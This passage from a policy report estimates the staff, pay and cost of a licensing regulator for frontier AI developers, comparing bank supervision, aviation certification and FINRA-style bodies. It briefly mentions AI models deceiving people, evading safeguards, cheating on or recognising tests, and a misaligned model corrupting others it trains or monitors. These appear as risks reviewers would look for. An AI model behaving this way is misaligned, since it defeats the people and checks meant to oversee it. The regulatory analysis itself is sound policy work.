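3. Between examinations, the team meets the bank's managers and directors and reads its internal reports.
4. When examiners find a serious weakness, they send the board a "matter requiring attention". The bank has 30 days to reply with a plan, and examiners check its progress every quarter.
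5. The team rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. These ratings, known as CAMELS, are normally confidential.
6. If the ratings are poor or the bank is slow to fix a problem, the OCC can seek an informal agreement, then issue formal orders and fines.

A large bank makes millions of transactions a day, and examiners do not try to review them all. Curry (2012), then head of the OCC, told Congress in *Testimony of Thomas J. Curry* that examiners mainly check whether the bank's own controls work, and look more closely where results differ from what they expected. An AI supervisor could similarly check how a developer's staff decide which misuse alerts to investigate, and then examine a sample of those decisions, instead of reading customers' conversations with a model.

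Much of a supervisor's work is following up on concerns it has already raised. The OCC issued 6,775 supervisory concerns between January 2018 and May 2023, or about 1,250 a year. GAO found that banks generally resolved them within 12 to 18 months, though about 12 per cent stayed open for more than four years. Checking a concern every quarter for 15 months takes about five checks.

### Staff and budgets

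The OCC expected to have 2,767 full-time equivalents and spend $1.2 billion in fiscal 2026, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. That is about $435,000 per person, close to the $456,000 in the Institute for Progress costing. The agency expected its staff to fall by about a fifth, from 3,482 full-time equivalents a year earlier.

Supervision takes 89 per cent of the OCC's staff. Chartering, which covers new banks, mergers and branches, is the closest thing the OCC has to licensing and takes less than 2 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for licensing at the NRC. Most of the OCC's applications are also simple. It decided 780 in fiscal 2025, of which 542 concerned branches, and refused none, according to the annual report reproduced in Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Financial Statements* (2026).

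Banks pay for about 94 per cent of the OCC's operations through twice-yearly fees. The agency started fiscal 2026 with about $1.8 billion in unspent funds, more than a year's spending. A reserve like that would protect an AI regulator with only ten fee-payers if one of them left the market, although the regulator would need years of surplus fees to build it.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers. In the mid-2020s it had well over 1,000 staff and a budget of more than £300 million. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers and the model for some AI proposals, had roughly 4,000 staff and a budget of more than $1 billion. These totals are approximate, and they are of little use for estimating the staff and budget needed to supervise large firms, because both bodies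 also oversee many small ones.

### From examiners per bank to supervisors per developer

The OCC offers a better ratio because counts of its examiners at large banks are published. In March 2018 it had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, according to GAO, or 36 per bank. The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade group, later reported that 63.8 per cent of the OCC's 3,509 employees were examiners and that 31 per cent of those worked on large banks, which makes about 694 people (ICBA (2023)). GAO counted 28 banks in the programme in March 2024, so there were about 25 examiners per bank. If the same shares still hold after the staff cuts, the ratio is now about 20.

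The biggest banks get more examiners. Curry put the OCC's on-site team at JPMorgan Chase at about 65 in 2012, with other specialists in support. Several agencies examine the same bank, so the total is higher. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, puts the total at the largest banks in the hundreds but calls its evidence anecdotal.

The table applies these ratios, and two from the Federal Reserve's supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, to AI developers. The last column uses the OCC's $435,000 per person and leaves out the one-third of OCC employees who are not examiners.

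| Source of the ratio | Supervisors per firm | 5 developers | 10 developers | 25 developers | Yearly cost for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank, before March 2021 | 8 | 40 | 80 | 200 | $35M |
| Silicon Valley Bank, from March 2021 | 20 | 100 | 200 | 500 | $87M |
| OCC large banks, 2023–24 | 25 | 125 | 250 | 625 | $109M |
| OCC large banks, 2018 | 36 | 180 | 360 | 900 | $157M |
| JPMorgan Chase, 2012 | 65 | 325 | 650 | 1,625 | $283M |

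Supervisory team size rises more slowly than bank size. Silicon Valley Bank had about $212 billion in assets when it failed, the OCC's large banks averaged about $505 billion in 2018, and JPMorgan's main bank had $1.8 trillion in 2012. JPMorgan's main bank was more than eight times the size of Silicon Valley Bank, but its supervisory team was only about three times as large. This crude comparison mixes two regulators and three dates, but the pattern makes sense because even a modest bank's team needs someone who understands each kind of risk, and a modest AI developer's team would too.

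These ratios probably overstate s for a licensing regulator. Bank examiners do all their checking through supervision, whereas an AI regulator would do much of it when a developer applies for a license. The 40 reviewers for the middle caseload already amount to four per developer. A large bank also has more lines of business than an AI developer, from mortgages to derivatives trading.

A team of eight could have a lead supervisor, two people following what the company's models can do, and one each for safeguards, security, internal use of models, incidents and licence conditions, and management. The regulator could adjust the team to the size of the company, as the OCC does. With 12 people at each of the five leading developers and four at each of five smaller ones, it would need 80 in all. This estimate rests on a judgement about tasks, and no regulator has tested it. If the law licensed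 companies and let them release models without approval for each one, 20 people per developer would be a safer assumption.

### Why an AI developer resembles a bank

Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast banks with drug companies. Once a company has made and shipped a drug, little it does later can make that drug more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers resemble banks because they keep operating their models after release. For example, a new way to bypass the safeguards could make a model more dangerous months after its approval.

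Problems can also spread between a company's models. If a developer uses a misaligned model to train or monitor its other models, the fault could affect all of them, and a reviewer who looked only at the newest model might miss it. A supervisor who followed the whole company would be more likely to find the source. There are so few companies at the frontier that a regulator could feasibly give each its own team.

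JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012 show that a serious risk can arise inside a company. The office that managed the bank's own assets and liabilities lost about $2 billion on trades that began as protection against credit losses. No customer had bought a faulty product, so a regulator that approved products would have had nothing to review. The closest AI equivalent is a developer's internal use of a model it has not released.

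The case is also a warning about relying on large teams. The OCC's examiners had received reports on the original strategy, which the bank changed in late 2011 and early 2012. In April, examiners met managers about the trades and demanded more details, but were still assessing the position when its value fell sharply at the end of the month.

### What banks can measure

When the losses became public, Curry could tell Congress that they did not threaten the bank's solvency. JPMorgan's main bank had lost about $2 billion and had $101 billion of core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. He could compare the two figures because both were in dollars and every large bank reports its capital under common rules.

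An AI supervisor could not make that comparison. If a developer reported that users had bypassed its biological safeguards 40 times in a month, no agreed scale would show whether this was a minor fault or close to a disaster. The developer would also have no equivalent of capital, a measured reserve of safety that the failures use up. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that models outgrow benchmarks, that results carry unreported uncertainty, and that a certificate from one date means little for a system that keeps changing. They conclude that an oversight body should certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day. Supervision of this kind is more useful but takes more work.

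Standard figures save bank supervisors a great deal of work by letting them compare hundreds of banks from regular reports and send examiners where the numbers look wrong. This is partly why the OCC can oversee 1,010 institutions with about 2,100 examiners. Without such figures, AI supervisors would spend more time interpreting each company's reports.

The public can also accept more failure from banks than from AI developers. Curry said that risk management is not meant to eliminate losses, and banks hold capital because some losses are inevitable. A frontier AI regulator would exist mainly to prevent catastrophes that no reserve could cover, so copying a bank regulator's staffing would not give the same protection.

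### Was Silicon Valley Bank short of supervisors?

Silicon Valley Bank, which served mainly technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review of its own role seven weeks later.

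Staffing was part of the problem. About eight people supervised the bank until it passed $100 billion in assets and moved into a more closely supervised group. A new team of 20 started in March 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. The earlier examiners generally came from pools that dealt with smaller banks, and may have had less experience of such a complex one. Across the whole system, the Federal Reserve cut its supervisory staff by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while banking assets grew by 37 per cent.

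The larger team found problems, issuing six findings on liquidity (the bank's ability to meet withdrawals) in November 2021 and three on governance and risk management in May 2022. Yet the bank kept a satisfactory liquidity rating, partly because staff doubted that they could reasonably change a rating they had confirmed only months earlier. Supervisors did not downgrade the bank in any category until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to make the bank fix its weaknesses, but the bank failed before they delivered it. By then it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

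The review lists resources as one of several reasons for the delay, but focuses much more on how supervisors made decisions. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about the bank's information technology because they expected policymakers not to pursue it. More examiners could have found the interest-rate risk sooner, but 20 more under the same pressure would probably have added to the list of unresolved findings. The evidence suggests that unwillingness to act was a larger failure than the lack of resources.

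That conclusion is open to challenge because Federal Reserve staff wrote the review quickly, and critics of the Federal Reserve's supervision policy could have reasons to stress culture over resources. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* announces a new study by an outside firm, Starling, partly because the first review was rushed and limited in scope. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) raises the question of whether the new study is a waste of government money.

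A regulator can have enough staff and still lack expertise. Mike Kirk, who led OCC teams at JPMorgan and Citi, told Banking Dive that the agency missed problems at Citi for a long time because it didn't have enough expertise "in the right seats". Citi's ratings were still satisfactory when Kirk's team found how widespread the problems were.

The Federal Reserve had no defined plan for moving Silicon Valley Bank into the stricter group, so it built the new team after the bank had crossed the threshold. Some supervisors had held back earlier because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards too soon. An AI developer could grow even faster than the bank did, so a licensing regulator should start assembling a team before the company meets the legal definition of a covered developer.

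Licensing would partly solve the problem of supervisors' reluctance to act, because a developer could not release a new model until reviewers approved it. After release, the regulator would have to act to suspend the licence, so hesitation would benefit the developer, as it benefited Silicon Valley Bank. GAO has asked Congress to consider rules that would force bank supervisors to act on warning signs such as poor management before a bank's capital falls. An AI law could similarly suspend a licence automatically if, for example, a developer missed the deadline for fixing a serious security flaw. The regulator would still need enough supervisors to notice missed deadlines and check whether repairs worked.

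## What would it cost to hire people able to judge a safety case?

Paying 50 senior reviewers $600,000 a year each, instead of the $195,200 the Institute for Progress assumed, would add about $24 million to a licensing regulator's yearly budget. They would still earn less than half what Anthropic spends on its average employee. Some people have left leading developers for government at far lower pay, so salary is only part of the problem. A government can also lose good candidates through slow hiring, political reversals and conflict-of-interest rules.

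### The pay gap

UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, according to The Star. That is about $195,000, almost the same as the ordinary US federal limit of $195,200. The EU AI Office pays less, with job advertisements in 2025 offering between $55,000 and $120,000, Transformer reported, although EU staff pay little tax.

Leading developers don't publish what they pay researchers, but Anthropic had to disclose its total pay bill before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives the average cost as $106,920 per employee a month, or $1.28 million a year. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's stock awards alone at an average of $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Both averages cover all staff, including sales and administration, so researchers probably earn more. Stock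 awards also rise and fall with the company's value, so these figures are a rough guide to what a recruit would give up. Even so, Anthropic's average is more than six times the federal limit.

### Ways round the limit

American agencies can hire specialists outside the ordinary pay scale or the ordinary hiring process in several ways.

| Route | What it allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Special scientific posts | Senior researchers work above the ordinary grades | Pay stopped at about $226,000 in 2025 |
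| Excepted service | The agency skips the usual competitive hiring process | Hiring is faster, but pay is not necessarily higher |
| Secondment | A university or non-profit lends an employee, and the agency can refund the salary | The main federal scheme excludes profit-making companies and limits a placement to four years |
| Critical technical experts | The agency ignores most pay and hiring laws for a few people | Congress limits the number and the pay |
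| Separate pay scale | The agency sets salaries for all its staff, as the OCC does | Congress has to grant the power |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), Obernolte's bill to put the American testing institute into law, shows how narrow such an exception can be. The draft of 16 June would let the Secretary of Commerce appoint at most 15 critical technical experts, each paid no more than the Vice President's official salary of roughly $290,000. Obernolte offered and then withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire "a sufficient number" of experts, according to the House Science Committee's summary. The summary mentions no change to the pay limit, so the limit would apparently have stayed.

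Fifteen experts might make a real difference to a small testing institute, but a licensing regulator could need all of them for the full 90 days to review one unusually difficult safety case.

Other bills would also allow higher pay for a few specialists. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would let the centre exceed the usual government pay limits for its critical technical experts, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A Senate bill would keep an existing power to hire such experts in force until 2035, according to Congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

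A separate pay scale would suit a licensing regulator better, because it could cover every reviewer and supervisor. Congress let the OCC and other bank regulators set their own pay decades ago, partly so that they could compete with banks for staff. Their pay is still not close to the AI industry's. The OCC's entire budget is about $435,000 per employee, and salary is only part of that. Paying reviewers $600,000 would also be hard to defend politically, since the President earns $400,000.

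### Fifty reviewers at $600,000

The added cost depends on how much of the regulator's other spending rises with salaries:

Added cost = N × (new salary − old salary) × (1 + v)

N is the number of reviewers, and v is the extra cost of benefits and other expenses for each extra dollar of salary. With 50 reviewers, the salary difference is $404,800 per reviewer.

| Assumption | v | Added cost a year |
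|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 0 | $20.2M |
| Some benefits rise with salary | 0.2 | $24.3M |
| The Institute for Progress multiplier of 1.8 applies in full | 0.8 | $36.4M |

Applying the full multiplier to a higher salary overstates the cost. At a salary of $195,200, it allows $156,160 for benefits, premises and administration. At $600,000, it would allow $480,000, though a better-paid reviewer does not need a larger office or a more expensive security clearance, and health insurance costs about the same. Pension contributions and some payroll taxes do rise with pay, and a reasonable guess is that they add 20 cents for each extra dollar of salary (v = 0.2). On that assumption, each senior reviewer would cost about $837,000 a year instead of the usual $350,000 or so.

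Matching Anthropic's average pay would add about $54 million a year for the same 50 people, not counting other costs. That is a lot for an agency of this size, but small compared with the NRC's budget of nearly $1 billion.

Paying 2.4 times as much for a reviewer who has trained frontier models probably won't make reviews 2.4 times as fast, but that reviewer may notice problems that others would miss, such as the doubtful answer about training that METR's reviewers got Anthropic to correct.

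Some reviewers, such as statisticians and safety engineers, don't need experience at an AI company. If only 20 of the 50 posts needed people from frontier development, the added cost would fall to just under $10 million. The regulator would then have two pay levels within one team, and the lower-paid experts might well ask for a raise.

### Why people join, and why they don't

Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that recruitment at the EU AI Office took several months and that some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. The office still had not filled the post of lead scientific adviser, for which applications had closed in December 2024. The Commission hires only EU citizens and tries to balance nationalities, which further shrinks the pool of candidates. Low pay made these problems worse, but a higher salary would not have brought back candidates who had already taken other jobs.

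At least two of the EU AI Office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. UK AISI pays more, but it also accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and its founders freed it from much of the civil service's usual procedure. Any of these could explain the moves. At least one specialist had gone the other way, from UK AISI to the EU office's safety unit, and these are too few moves to conclude that pay was decisive.

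UK AISI is the best evidence that the work itself can make up for lower pay. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, The Star reports, and some describe their time at AISI as a "tour of duty". Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. But this evidence covers only people who took the job. Without knowing how many turned it down, we can't tell how many more a higher salary would have attracted.

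The same people might also find licensing less appealing. At UK AISI they can attack the newest models and do original research. Reviewers at a licensing regulator would spend more time reading a company's evidence and writing decisions that could withstand an appeal. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that many UK AISI staff may work only on advanced models, outside any regulatory system. A licensing regulator might therefore have to pay more than UK AISI does, or let reviewers spend part of each year on research.

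In the United States, politics has been an obstacle even after a candidate agreed to serve. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead its testing institute. It then replaced him with Chris Fall before he had finished joining, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Fall resigned after a few months, ABC News reported. A specialist thinking of leaving a million-dollar job would have good reason to worry about how long a government post would last. A fixed term with protection against dismissal would help and would cost very little.

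American officials recognise that low pay and slow hiring are both problems. A group of lawmakers introduced the AI Talent Act in December 2025 because companies "can hire faster and pay more" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that people able to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to join the government for "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026).

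Fast hiring matters more when reviewers don't stay long. Suppose each reviewer stays for two years and replacing one takes six months. Each post is then empty for six months in every 30, or a fifth of the time, so the regulator needs 50 posts to keep 40 reviewers at work. If hiring took two months, it would need 44 posts. Either way, it would have to hire about 20 reviewers a year. If reviewers stayed for four years, it would have to hire only about ten a year, so keeping people longer may be worth more than attracting them with a high starting salary.

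### Hiring from the companies under review

Most people who know how to train a frontier model learned it at a company that the regulator would license. Nguyen and colleagues expect skilled evaluators to be the scarcest resource for an American oversight body, because the expertise has become concentrated in the private sector. A ban on hiring from developers would exclude many of the best candidates. But a reviewer who came from a developer might own its shares, have worked on the model under review or hope to work there again.

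Shares are the most expensive of these problems to solve. American law generally bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, so a recruit with shares in an applicant must usually sell them or stay off its case. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the average Anthropic employee's holding at about $44 million. A typical recruit would have much less, because at least 400 early employees with $100 million or more each raise the average. If the total includes the seven founders, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million.

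Even a willing recruit could not sell all their stock at once. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10 per cent of theirs on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. A rule that required a full sale before starting work would stop them from joining the regulator for months. If they could start immediately but could not work on Anthropic's licence applications, the regulator would lose their help on the models they knew best.

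Selling shares early can also mean giving up large gains. Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and $1.5 trillion when it went public. A stake sold at the earlier value could have grown as much as 375-fold, before dilution from later share issues. Hogarth told the New York Times that the choice was "expensive" but right. Other candidates with that much to lose might not apply.

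A reviewer's future employment is harder to regulate. Someone who hopes to work for a developer next year may be reluctant to refuse its application. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict rules that make evaluation "a profession rather than a waystation" to a job at a frontier company. They also propose stable careers and scholarships that students repay through government service. These measures would widen the pool of reviewers, but a new graduate would need years of experience before leading a review.

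The regulator could impose a cooling-off period, during which former reviewers cannot work for a developer. No published study appears to have measured how many recruits such a rule would deter. A reviewer who spends two years at the regulator on $600,000 a year, instead of earning Anthropic's average pay, gives up about $1.4 million. A one-year cooling-off period with no income would raise that loss to about $2.6 million.

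The regulator could soften the rule by paying people while they wait. If a quarter of the 50 senior reviewers left each year, paying each of them a full year's salary would cost about $7.5 million a year. A narrower rule would cost less. Federal law bars former officials from representing a company to the government on a specific matter they handled, but it usually lets them work for that company. An AI law could keep that approach for most reviewers and require a paid break only for those who had decided their new employer's applications.

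Clear rules are also safer than approving each person separately. In September 2026, Matt Clifford joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a British public research funder. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards. Clifford gave up the chair five days after joining, under pressure from senior members of Parliament (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). ARIA does not regulate Anthropic, but if a licensing regulator made a similar arrangement with a reviewer, an applicant refused a licence could use it to challenge the decision in court.

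Nguyen and colleagues suggest a way to use industry staff without giving them a say in decisions. Frontier companies could lend engineers to build testing tools that all evaluators share, while other people carry out the evaluations. For example, an OpenAI engineer could improve the software that runs the tests but would not help decide whether Anthropic may release a model.

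## How much of the review could outside bodies or AI tools do?

Outside reviewers and AI tools could probably save a licensing regulator between a fifth and two-fifths of its review hours. They could run many of the tests, but the regulator's staff would still have to judge the safety case, check the outsiders' work and defend the decision. American aviation is a useful comparison because its regulator delegates most certification work to manufacturers' employees.

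### The case for a small regulator

Supporters of a small regulator think government can't pay enough or move fast enough to review frontier models itself. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the US brokers' regulator. Developers would at first share their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or gets round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

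Demis Hassabis has proposed a U.S.-led global AI watchdog that would use outside auditors to help with its assessments, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The watchdog would write its first tests in consultation with developers, then learn to write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Most of its money would come from industry, because it would need top researchers and a great deal of computing. Hassabis wanted it running "before year-end".

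Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, argues more fully for the same model. A good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn, but Congress has repeatedly let industries set up and fund their own regulators under government supervision. People from the industry can write technical rules faster than officials can, and each developer wants its rivals inspected. Thomas adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private non-profit. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control.

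Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The body would then not have to rely on ten developers for fees.

Even under this plan, a public supervisor would have to approve the body's rules and budget, hear appeals, decide which companies are covered, punish major violations and inspect the body. Thomas would build this supervisor around the part of the American testing institute that evaluates models before release, so the government would keep its own testers.

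Hassabis's plan might not reduce the number of reviewers either. Once developers had to pass the standards body's tests before release, that body would effectively be a licensing regulator. It would receive the same applications and need about as many people to judge them, though they would be privately employed.

### What became of the White House plan

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in July, but it was still unclear how the regulator would be funded and what it would test, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration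 Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The government had not created the regulator by early December 2026.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors who receive reports from all of them. None of the layers includes a government reviewer, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

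### Who pays the evaluators, and what they may see

Nguyen and colleagues think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but they object to leaving its funding and access unsettled. If AI companies pay the people who judge their models, those people would be in a similar position to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by giving public members a majority on its board, currently 12 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues doubt this is enough, because public members can also develop conflicts of interest.

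The other weakness is that outside evaluators now see a model only if its developer agrees, under a confidentiality agreement that covers a single release. A developer unhappy with a critical report could deny the evaluator access to later models. Scarce talent makes this worse, since evaluators can't keep up with the newest models without access to them.

Their remedy is to separate three functions and pay for each differently:

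- Neutral money, with nothing from AI companies, would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested".
- Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators get comparable results.
- Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND could contribute its experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

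Developers would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so they could not withdraw one while still offering the other. The access would have to include models they use only internally.

This would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, and a licensing regulator could save work by using the shared tools. But the regulator would have to spend some of the time it saved judging which institutions were competent and whether their findings were sound. An evaluator with early access to every company's models would also be a prime target for spies, so each additional institution would need strong security.

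Few outside organisations could do the review yet. OpenAI wants the government to certify outside assessors and give them grants. Khan replies that a market for assessors would have to start from nothing, and that with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent. An outside market makes more sense in a field like auditing, where thousands of clients can support competing firms.

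Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, used nine industries to work out which audits governments should do themselves. They suggest that private firms, under public supervision, audit security and company governance and run tests that need only ordinary use of a model. They suggest that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Even with this division, they expect a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for auditing.

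### How aviation delegates certification

Amodei has called for an aviation-style agency that could block a model's release from its first day, while Hassabis prefers the FINRA model, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The choice sounds like one between public and private review, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves most of its certification work to industry. The process for a new airliner runs roughly as follows:

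1. The manufacturer submits certification plans, which explain how it will show that each part of the aircraft meets the rules.
2. FAA engineers decide which parts of the work to keep and which to delegate.
3. Designated employees of the manufacturer review the drawings, analyses and test results, and certify on the FAA's behalf that they comply. The manufacturer pays their salaries.
4. FAA staff supervise these delegates, do the work they have kept, and issue the final certificate.

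The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that delegates, including independent ones, did more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification work. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

Elwell was testifying after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated about a third of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing at the start of the project and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016.

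An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Information about the software had reached different FAA teams in fragments. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing delegates, or one for every 33. The panel did not say how many staff would have been enough, but it told the FAA to review whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers. The House Transportation Committee's inquiry also drew attention to pressure on the delegates. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

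More staff might not have prevented the crashes if each person had still seen only part of the design. Congress responded in 2020 by changing what the FAA may delegate and strengthening its oversight. The FAA must now approve individual delegates, and it must examine the safety assumptions behind critical new features before delegating work on them.

That restriction matters a great deal for AI, because delegates in aviation mostly check familiar kinds of parts against detailed rules, whereas a frontier safety case has few detailed rules to meet and may rely on several new arguments. An AI developer's employees would also make poor delegates, because many own shares in the company whose licence they would be deciding on. The 90 per cent figure is therefore far too high for AI.

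Stein and colleagues rank aviation among the industries where public bodies are heavily involved in audits, even though the FAA delegates review work. This is because their measure also includes who writes the methods, who makes the final judgement and who audits the auditors. A regulator can keep these jobs while delegating most of the hours spent on review.

### Money saved and money moved

If a licensing regulator handed the work of ten reviewers to an industry-funded body, it would save $3.5 million a year at the Institute for Progress rate of about $350,000 per reviewer. If that body paid ten engineers Thomas's figure of $1 million each, industry would spend $10 million a year, before overheads. Keeping two people to check the results would reduce the regulator's saving to $2.8 million. Taxpayers would pay less, but the country as a whole would spend about $7 million more a year on the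 same reviews.

The extra spending could be worthwhile if it bought expertise the government could not hire. But if the aim is only to spare taxpayers, the regulator could charge developers for its own reviews, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, and would not have to give outsiders any part of the judgement.

Financial auditing offers some evidence on how many people it takes to check outside reviewers. Companies choose and pay their own auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the audit firms. In the mid-2020s the board had roughly 900 staff and a budget of about $400 million. Public companies paid perhaps $15 billion to $20 billion a year in audit fees, so oversight cost between 2 and 3 per cent of the amount spent on audits.

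That percentage would be misleading for AI. Three per cent of 40 reviewers is about one person, who could not know enough biology, cybersecurity and machine learning to check everyone else. The accounting board can also work from a sample. It examines parts of several hundred audits a year and has very roughly one employee for each, including lawyers, rule-writers and support staff. A licensing regulator would have to examine every outside review of a new model, because each one could lead to a release. At one employee per review, the 20 full reviews in the middle caseload would need 20 people, half as many as doing all the work in-house.

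The inspections also show why checking is necessary. The board's staff found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The staff chose many of those audits for their apparent risk, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, the audit firms had experience and detailed standards to work to, and AI assessors would have neither at first.

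### What AI tools could shorten

OpenAI suggests that outside assessors could use AI in their reviews, and a licensing regulator could do the same. AI tools could check whether an application is complete, recalculate its statistics, compare its claims with the underlying test results and find similar arguments in earlier cases. The largest saving might come from test transcripts, which are too long for people to read in full. A tool could mark 50 passages where a model seems to have cheated or recognised the test, and a reviewer could read those and a random sample of the rest.

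The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. During a trial before the launch, one reviewer said the technology did in minutes work that used to take three days. Weeks after the launch, CNN reported complaints from other employees that Elsa had invented studies and misdescribed real ones, so they had to check its answers. Neither account measures the time saved over a whole review. Models have improved a lot since then, so the error rate is probably lower now, but an occasional invented study could still be serious if it supported a decision to grant a licence.

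An AI regulator would have the additional problem that the companies making the best tools would also be its applicants. Elsa was reportedly built on Anthropic's Claude. If the regulator used Claude, it would be relying on the applicant's own product to review an Anthropic model, and on a competitor's product to review an OpenAI model. Models from different companies may also share blind spots, so agreement between two of them would be less reassuring than agreement between two independent experts. The regulator could plant known errors in old applications and measure how many each tool finds.

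An official must still be responsible for the decision and, if a developer appeals against a refusal, explain to a court which evidence was decisive and why. The official can use an AI summary to find that evidence, but needs to have read and understood the evidence itself. Otherwise the regulator would be in much the same position as the FAA with Boeing's MCAS software, approving work that its own staff did not understand.

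### The share that could leave

A full review takes about 2,500 hours in the middle case. Below is an estimate of how many of those hours outside bodies or AI tools could replace. The regulator is assumed to spend one hour checking for every five it hands over. That is far more oversight than the FAA's one overseer for 33 delegates, because inquiries questioned whether the FAA had enough people and because AI arguments are less familiar. The other figures are judgements about each task.

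| Task | Hours now | Could leave, cautious case | Could leave, generous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check structure and evidence | 1,200 | 200 | 500 |
| Rerun or extend tests | 480 | 240 | 380 |
| Try to defeat safeguards | 360 | 120 | 260 |
| Question the developer | 240 | 0 | 40 |
| Write the decision | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent checking the results | | −110 | −240 |
| Net reduction | 2,480 | 450 (18%) | 940 (38%) |

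In the cautious case, outsiders run half of the tests and a third of the attacks on safeguards, while AI tools save the regulator's staff some reading. The generous case assumes that qualified assessors exist, that the law guarantees them access, and that AI tools have passed the regulator's own trials. Outside biologists and statisticians could then check much of the evidence, but the staff would still decide whether it supported the developer's conclusion.

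If amendments divide in the same way, the middle caseload would need 7 to 15 fewer reviewers than the original 40. The regulator would still need as many supervisors as before, plus a few new staff to certify assessors and investigate poor work. A new regulator should plan on a reduction of about a fifth, because there are not yet enough assessors to support a larger one.

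## What total does the arithmetic give?

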